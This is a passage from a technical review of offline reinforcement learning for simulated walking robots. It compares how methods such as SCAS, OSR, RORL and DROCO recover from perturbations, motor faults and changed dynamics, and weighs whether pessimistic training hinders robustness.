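Mao and colleagues ran a clearer test, adding Gaussian noise of size 0.5 to the policy's actions for 0 to 40 steps of an episode. They used three Hopper datasets and the Walker2d medium-expert dataset, with five training runs each. SCAS scored higher than CQL, TD3+BC and SDC at every level of disturbance, and its score fell less as the disturbance grew. They plotted these results as curves but didn't give the numbers.

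Before any disturbance was added, SCAS already led on the hopper's medium data, scoring 102.5 while CQL, TD3+BC and SDC scored between 53.0 and 64.7. The undisturbed scores on the hopper's medium-expert data were much closer (109.7 for SCAS, 98.0 to 105.6 for the others), so a gap that opens there as the noise grows is better evidence of recovery. The test supports adding correction to an offline learner, but it doesn't show whether offline learners recover worse than other kinds, because it left out behavior cloning, IQL and online-trained policies.

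The ranking among the correction methods is less certain than their advantage over CQL. For the hopper's medium-replay data in the nominal environment, Jiang and colleagues report scores of 96.7 for OSR and 48.2 for SDC. When Mao and colleagues reran both methods, OSR scored 42.1 and SDC 94.8.

### How far off course do the practice states go?

SCAS adds very little noise in training. It divides each state variable by its standard deviation in the dataset, then adds noise of size 0.003. If the hopper's tilt has a standard deviation of 0.2 radians, the noise typically changes the tilt by 0.0006 radians, or about 0.03 degrees. A hard push could tip the hopper a thousand times further.

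More noise doesn't solve this. On medium-expert data, raising OSR's noise from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the hopper's score from 112.9 to 17.1, and raising it to 0.1 cut Walker2d's from 114.1 to 16.8. SCAS also did much worse in ant mazes with noise of size 1. Zhang and colleagues explain that too much noise puts the target too far from the predicted next state to be a useful guide. These methods train the policy to get back in a single step, which for the hopper is 8 milliseconds. No torque can straighten a badly tilted hopper that quickly, though a series of good actions might do it over more steps.

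Policies with such mild practice probably withstand 20 or 40 bad steps because they correct small errors before these add up and because they stay in safer states. According to Mao and colleagues, SCAS trained without noise still kept the robot from leaving the states covered by the data, but was less reliable at bringing it back. The practice may also teach the network how quickly its action should change at the edge of the data, and small ReLU networks tend to continue that trend further out. None of these effects amounts to learning how to recover from a real fall.

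The noise is unrealistic in direction as well as size. Gaussian noise shifts each joint angle and speed separately, but in a real stumble they change together, so many practice states may be postures that no stumble produces. *Compositional Conservatism* (2024) creates off-course states by running a learned model backwards from a logged state. At each of several steps, the model takes a randomly chosen logged action and predicts the earlier state from which that action would have led to the current one. If the model's predictions are right, every state created this way has a known route of one or more steps back to the dataset. But the model is least reliable far from the dataset, where these routes begin.

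### When the physics stays changed

After a passing push, the nominal physics applies again, so a correction based on it is appropriate. Under a lasting change, the dynamics model is wrong at every step, but the correction can still help, as the one-number robot shows. Suppose a steady wind adds 0.06 to the robot's deviation at each step. Without the correction, the deviation goes from 0 to 0.06, 0.09, 0.105 and 0.116, and keeps growing. The corrected policy has learned to bring any deviation up to 0.15 back to 0.05 or less, so with the wind the deviation never exceeds 0.11. If, instead of the wind, the factor 1.2 becomes 1.5, the correction raises the recovery limit from 0.14 to 0.26.

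In both cases the learned action is the wrong size but in the right direction. The same would be true of Reichlin and colleagues' arm if a worn gearbox let it cover only 70% of each commanded movement. Its recovery commands would still point towards the demonstrations, and the arm would arrive later. But if a fault reversed the robot's motor, giving $x'=1.2x-u$, the stronger correction would drive the robot away faster. A hopper with a stiff joint is probably somewhere between these cases, because the right torque depends on how several joints move together.

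A changed robot may also be unable to return to the logged states. A hopper with a stiff knee might never reach the bent posture from which the logged hops begin, and its best remaining gait could consist entirely of states outside the log. A policy that keeps steering towards the old postures would then interfere with that gait.

Returning to familiar states can be a mistake even when it is possible. In the example of the ledge and the detour, if an agent trained on the log of mostly ledge crossings is on the detour in the rain, a correction towards familiar states leads it back to the slippery ledge. SCAS's value weights don't prevent this, because SCAS learns its values from the same dry-weather log, which gives the ledge a value of 10 instead of 1.

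Even for unchanged physics, Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023) argue in *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that SDC is too conservative, because mechanically returning to the data may not be the best behavior. Their method weighs returning to the data against the immediate reward. This helps when a problem lowers the reward immediately, but a hopper about to fall still earns nearly its full reward for the current step.

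*Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2026) introduces a more recent method, DASP (density-aware safety perception). It relaxes the target further by training the policy to prefer actions that lead to any densely logged region, rather than to a specific next state. Jiang, Jiang and Tan criticize OSR and SCAS for depending on separately trained dynamics models, which are hard to learn accurately from a log. DASP predicts outcomes and estimates their density with one compact network, but that network also learns from transitions logged under nominal physics, so its predictions would also be wrong if a joint became stiff. Jiang, Jiang and Tan tested recovery with the same brief knocks used to test OSR.

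Training against several possible versions of the physics is a more direct way to prepare for lasting changes. Still, researchers could easily find out how well correction alone handles such changes by running Ayabe and colleagues' motor-fault test on SCAS, OSR and DASP policies. The test requires only a policy's returns, so they could use it without modification.

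## Does pessimism get in the way of training for robustness?

Pessimism seems to hinder training for robustness somewhat, but the lack of data on altered robots is probably the bigger obstacle. The usual way to prepare a policy for weak motors or stiff joints is to train it on robots that have them, but a log from an unaltered robot contains no such experience. Researchers disagree about how much pessimism adds to the difficulty.

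### The claim that the two are incompatible

In October 2025, Ayabe and colleagues followed up their motor-fault tests with the stronger claim that conservative offline learning and robustness to altered actions "are incompatible". They argue that a weak motor needs larger commands than those in the logged data, and that pessimism keeps the policy from learning them.

They state this as a lemma. Suppose an offline method keeps its policy $\pi$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of the behavior policy in every state:

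$$D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\,\pi_\beta(\cdot|s)\big)\le\epsilon.$$

If the faulty robot needs actions further than $\epsilon$ away in some states, we can't generally expect the method to learn them from the log. For example, suppose a motor is at 70% strength, and the expert usually commands 0.5 in some posture and never more than 0.6. The compensating command is $0.5/0.7\approx0.71$, which is too far from the expert's commands.

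The lemma is nearly a tautology, since it assumes that the constraint rules out the necessary actions. Ayabe and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may become robust offline if the log covers those actions. They expect this to be rare under worst-case faults, which tend to require corrections in directions where the original policy performs badly.

Their proof also relies on the log having no outcomes from faulty robots, and that alone is enough to prevent a policy from learning to compensate for the fault. Suppose the expert's usual command were 0.4 instead of 0.5. The compensating command would then be 0.57, which is within the logged range, so IQL could choose it. But nothing in the log would lead IQL to do so, because 0.4 worked better on the healthy robot. The same would be true of a learner without any pessimism.

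Ayabe and colleagues describe the ideal as a policy whose executed actions stay the same with and without the fault. A policy that observes only the current state cannot achieve this, because in a given state it sends the same command whether or not the motor is faulty. It can instead learn a way of moving that works tolerably in both cases, and this may not require commands far from the logged ones.

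### Training on faulty robots

Their remedy is to train offline first and then online on robots with faults:

1. Train TD3+BC on an expert log for 5 million steps.
2. Search for motor faults that are especially harmful to the resulting policy.
3. Continue training online for a million steps with plain TD3, which has no cloning term, and apply these faults with probability $q$. For the hopper $q$ is 0.5, and for the half-cheetah and the ant it is 0.1.

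The same researchers had failed to get robust policies by altering the actions in a log, because the recorded outcomes didn't match the new actions. In online training, the simulator produces the real outcome of every faulty action.

These are normalized scores under faults found by search, with scores on healthy robots in brackets:

| Training | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline only | 13.7 (111.1) | 12.1 (96.6) | −21.0 (119.9) |
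| Offline, then online without faults | 16.7 (88.5) | 41.0 (92.7) | 32.9 (127.7) |
| Offline, then online with random faults | 57.4 (102.5) | 51.7 (93.7) | 56.2 (134.2) |
| Offline, then online with searched faults | 83.5 (84.3) | 55.3 (89.7) | 91.6 (130.0) |
| Online from scratch with searched faults | 57.0 (80.9) | 27.6 (34.2) | 24.0 (34.4) |

Pessimistic pretraining didn't stop these policies from becoming more robust later. They did better under faults than policies trained from scratch with faults, although the policies trained from scratch still ran poorly on the healthy half-cheetah and ant. Pretraining with IQL led to a similar result. After 3 million further steps of SAC with faults, scores under searched faults rose from 15.8 to 66.9 on the hopper, from 4.9 to 65.9 on the half-cheetah and from −24.0 to 113.9 on the ant. The same training lowered the score on the healthy hopper from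 107.6 to 73.6.

The table also gives some idea of what made the difference. Continuing to train online, without faults or the cloning term, gained 3 points on the hopper, 29 on the half-cheetah and 54 on the ant. Including searched faults in that training added another 67, 14 and 59 points. So on the hopper, removing the pessimism did very little by itself, though it might still have been necessary for the policy to learn from the faults.

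Ayabe and colleagues tested this by keeping the cloning term during training on faulty robots. The policies improved more slowly and reached slightly lower final scores on all three robots. This is evidence that the term hinders training for robustness, but by less than one would expect if the two were incompatible.

This was a mild test of the claim, though, because during online training the cloning term pulls the policy towards actions in the replay buffer, and more and more of these are the policy's own recent actions. The hopper's buffer had no expert data to begin with. A term that kept pulling the policy towards the expert log would probably do more harm.

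The improved scores are not worst-case scores either, because the search for the final test again looked for faults harmful to the *pretrained* policy.

The robustness also depended partly on the kind of fault. In a longer experiment, the researchers raised $q$ when the policy improved and lowered it when the policy got worse. After 3 million steps, the ant scored 118.5 under searched faults that stayed fixed for a whole episode. But under faults that changed at every step and were chosen to lower the value of the current action, it scored only 49.6, down from 72.1 before the online training.

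### Do robust methods gain less offline?

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published a broader comparison in their benchmark RobustRLlib. Its main experiment tested 14 robust learners and 6 standard ones in 220 altered settings, 110 for online learners and 110 for offline ones. They trained each learner five times with its usual procedure, froze the policy, and ran it for 20 episodes per setting.

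To measure what the robust methods add, the researchers subtracted the score of the standard learner on which each method is based:

| What the robust method changes | Training | Average gain (points) | 95% interval | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning updates | online | +5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 | 3 |
| Training environment | online | +6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 | 2 |
| Learning updates | offline | +3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 | 1 |
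| Logged data | offline | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 | 1 |
| Adds a generative model of the dynamics | offline | +2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 | 3 |

With every method weighted equally, the average gain is 5.9 points online and 2.2 offline. However, each side has only five methods, and two of the three offline intervals include zero. The intervals also cover only the variation between training runs of the same methods, so they don't show how much another method of the same kind would gain.

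All five offline methods in this comparison extend IQL, so the results provide little evidence about making TD3+BC or CQL more robust. The comparison also excludes RFQI, which adds a robust update to a pessimistic learner, and two other robust offline methods, RORL and RAMBO, because the benchmark has no matching standard learner for any of the three.

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the smaller offline gains. Fixed datasets may cover too few of the situations that the altered settings produce, and conservative updates may limit how much a robust method can improve the policy. The benchmark can't separate these explanations because it uses one dataset per task and doesn't vary the strength of the pessimism. Separating them would require training the same robust method on narrow and broad datasets, with weak and strong pessimism on each.

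Online methods also have access to the simulator. One of them, DR-SAC, trains on walking robots whose gravity, body shape and motor strength vary by up to 10%, and the test settings include changes of these kinds. An offline learner can't vary the physics during training, however weak its pessimism is. Two of the other online methods trained for about 5 million steps, while PPO, their base learner, trained for 2 million. The online and offline tests share only three of their six tasks. The gap in gains is therefore weak evidence that pessimism causes it.

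A strong base learner also leaves less room for improvement. The generative methods scored 9.8 points above the average of the six standard learners but only 2.5 above IQL, so plain IQL scored about 7.3 points above the average in altered settings without any training for robustness. This doesn't mean IQL is more robust than SAC or PPO, because the tasks differ, and on two of the six offline tasks the scale sets IQL's own nominal score to 100. The same calculation isn't possible for TD3+BC because none of the robust methods extends it.

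### Combining pessimism with worst-case training

The main argument that pessimism and robustness training are compatible is that some methods use both. RORL, from 2022, extends pessimism to states close to the logged ones. It adds a little noise to logged states and trains the policy and the Q-functions so that their outputs change little. It also lowers the values of actions in the noisy states when its ten Q-functions disagree.

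Chen and colleagues describe RORL as the strongest robust offline method in their benchmark. When they combined several changes, such as different masses, weaker motors and delayed commands, RORL and the strongest online method each scored less than half of their nominal scores.

RORL mainly protects against small errors in the observed state, and Ayabe and colleagues agree that this kind of robustness is compatible with pessimism. Their claim is about faults that alter the executed action.

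RAMBO, also from 2022, trains a policy partly on outcomes predicted by learned dynamics models. It adjusts the models to predict outcomes that are bad for the policy, while another term keeps them consistent with the log. But the models have to fit data from a healthy robot, so RAMBO, like other worst-case methods of this type, protects mostly against errors in the models. The version in RobustRLlib also has a cloning term. Based on the published averages, RAMBO's score in altered settings is about the same as plain IQL's.

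*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (December 2025) introduces DROCO, a method that trains on a small log from the nominal robot and a large log from a robot with different joints. The large log provides some information about altered physics.

The researchers first showed that IGDF, an existing method for this situation, was fragile. IGDF favors records from the second robot that resemble those from the nominal one. They trained it on the full expert log for the nominal hopper and a million steps from a hopper with restricted joints. The second hopper's foot could turn only 18 degrees each way instead of 45. When they restricted the nominal hopper's joints at test time, the policy lost 40.9% of its performance at the medium level and 72.4% at the hard level.

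The policy lost more at every level when trained with only a tenth of the nominal log. The researchers think it had overfitted to the recorded dynamics. The algorithm stayed the same, so the comparison suggests that data matters, but the proportions of the two logs also changed.

DROCO uses IQL to learn a policy, but changes the value targets for records from the second robot. It trains several dynamics models on the nominal log and asks each one where the nominal robot would have ended up. If $s'$ is the recorded next state and $s'_i$ is the prediction of model $i$, the target is

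$$y=r+\gamma\Big[V(s')-\beta\big(V(s')-\min_i V(s'_i)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose the recorded next state has a value of 250 and the models predict states worth 240, 230 and 225. With $\beta=1$, DROCO uses the lowest predicted value, 225. With $\beta=0.5$ it uses 237.5, and with $\beta=0$ it uses the recorded state's value, 250. Records from the nominal robot keep their ordinary targets. DROCO is therefore pessimistic both about actions, because of IQL, and about the states they lead to.

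An idealized version has a guarantee for changed physics. It takes the minimum over all states within some distance of $s'$, and the researchers prove that its policy earns at least its estimated value as long as the dynamics don't change too much. They measure the change by the Wasserstein distance, which for a deterministic simulator is how far the next state moves. A shift of a millimeter therefore counts as a small change, which it would not under total variation. The practical version lacks this guarantee because the models' predictions may not cover all the necessary states.

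The researchers compared DROCO with IGDF and another existing method, OTDF, on the half-cheetah. All three had expert logs from the nominal robot and from one with a nearly locked thigh joint. These are the losses relative to each method's nominal score:

| Change at test time | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint restriction, easy level | 19.3% | over 50% | over 50% |
| Body shape, easy level | 42.1% | 62.4% | 78.9% |
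| Lowest-value nearby state, scale 0.2 | 37.9% | 73.6% | 84.0% |

The last test doesn't correspond to any particular physical fault. After each step, an attacker examines the states near the true next state $s'$ and picks the one where the policy's action has the lowest value:

$$\bar s=\arg\min_{\tilde s:\,d(\tilde s,s')\le\epsilon}Q(\tilde s,\pi(\tilde s)).$$

A stiff joint wouldn't push the robot in the worst direction at every step. The test also favors DROCO, which trains on the lowest value among several possible next states.

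The test with altered body shapes is more informative, because neither log contained such bodies. DROCO's score fell from a nominal 67.4 to about 39, OTDF's from 79.6 to about 30, and IGDF's from 47.6 to about 10, so DROCO was a better choice than OTDF for the half-cheetah only when its body was altered. DROCO differs from its rivals in more than the worst-case target, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of that target. It does show that a learner can keep IQL's pessimism and still lose much less than other offline methods when the physics changes.

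### Policies that adapt after deployment

A policy that could work out which fault its robot has would not need one compromise for all of them.

Ball, Lu and colleagues tried this with offline data in *Augmented World Models* (2021). They trained a policy inside a learned dynamics model and altered the model's predictions to imitate different physics. During training, the policy received a description of the alteration as an extra input. At test time, it instead used an estimate based on the robot's recent movements. The policy could therefore practice with altered physics even though the log came from a single environment, but only with alterations the researchers had thought to include.

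In September 2026, Ni and colleagues made a more general case for adaptive policies, which can keep learning after deployment. They argue that pessimism can make these policies miss opportunities. If offline training makes an action extremely unlikely, the policy may never try it again, even where it would now work well. They want offline training to keep some of these actions available, and argue that an adaptive policy can still avoid unnecessary risks.

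One Bayesian approach they favor trains a policy for many possible environments that agree with the log but differ where the log has no data. After deployment, the policy uses its experience to infer which environment it is in. This approach is better suited to gaps in the log's coverage than to a stiff joint, because all of these environments share the healthy robot's recorded physics. To prepare the policy for the stiff joint, an engineer would have to add environments that contradict the log.

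RobustRLlib offers a little evidence on the value of memory. Its best online method under altered observations and actions, ATLA-SA-PPO, uses the last 100 steps to infer persistent disturbances. DR-SAC, which has no such memory, did best under changed dynamics. For a hopper, 100 steps last 0.8 seconds. The hoppers in Ayabe and colleagues' tests fell within a second or two under the worst motor faults, so an adaptive policy would have to identify the fault and correct for it before then.
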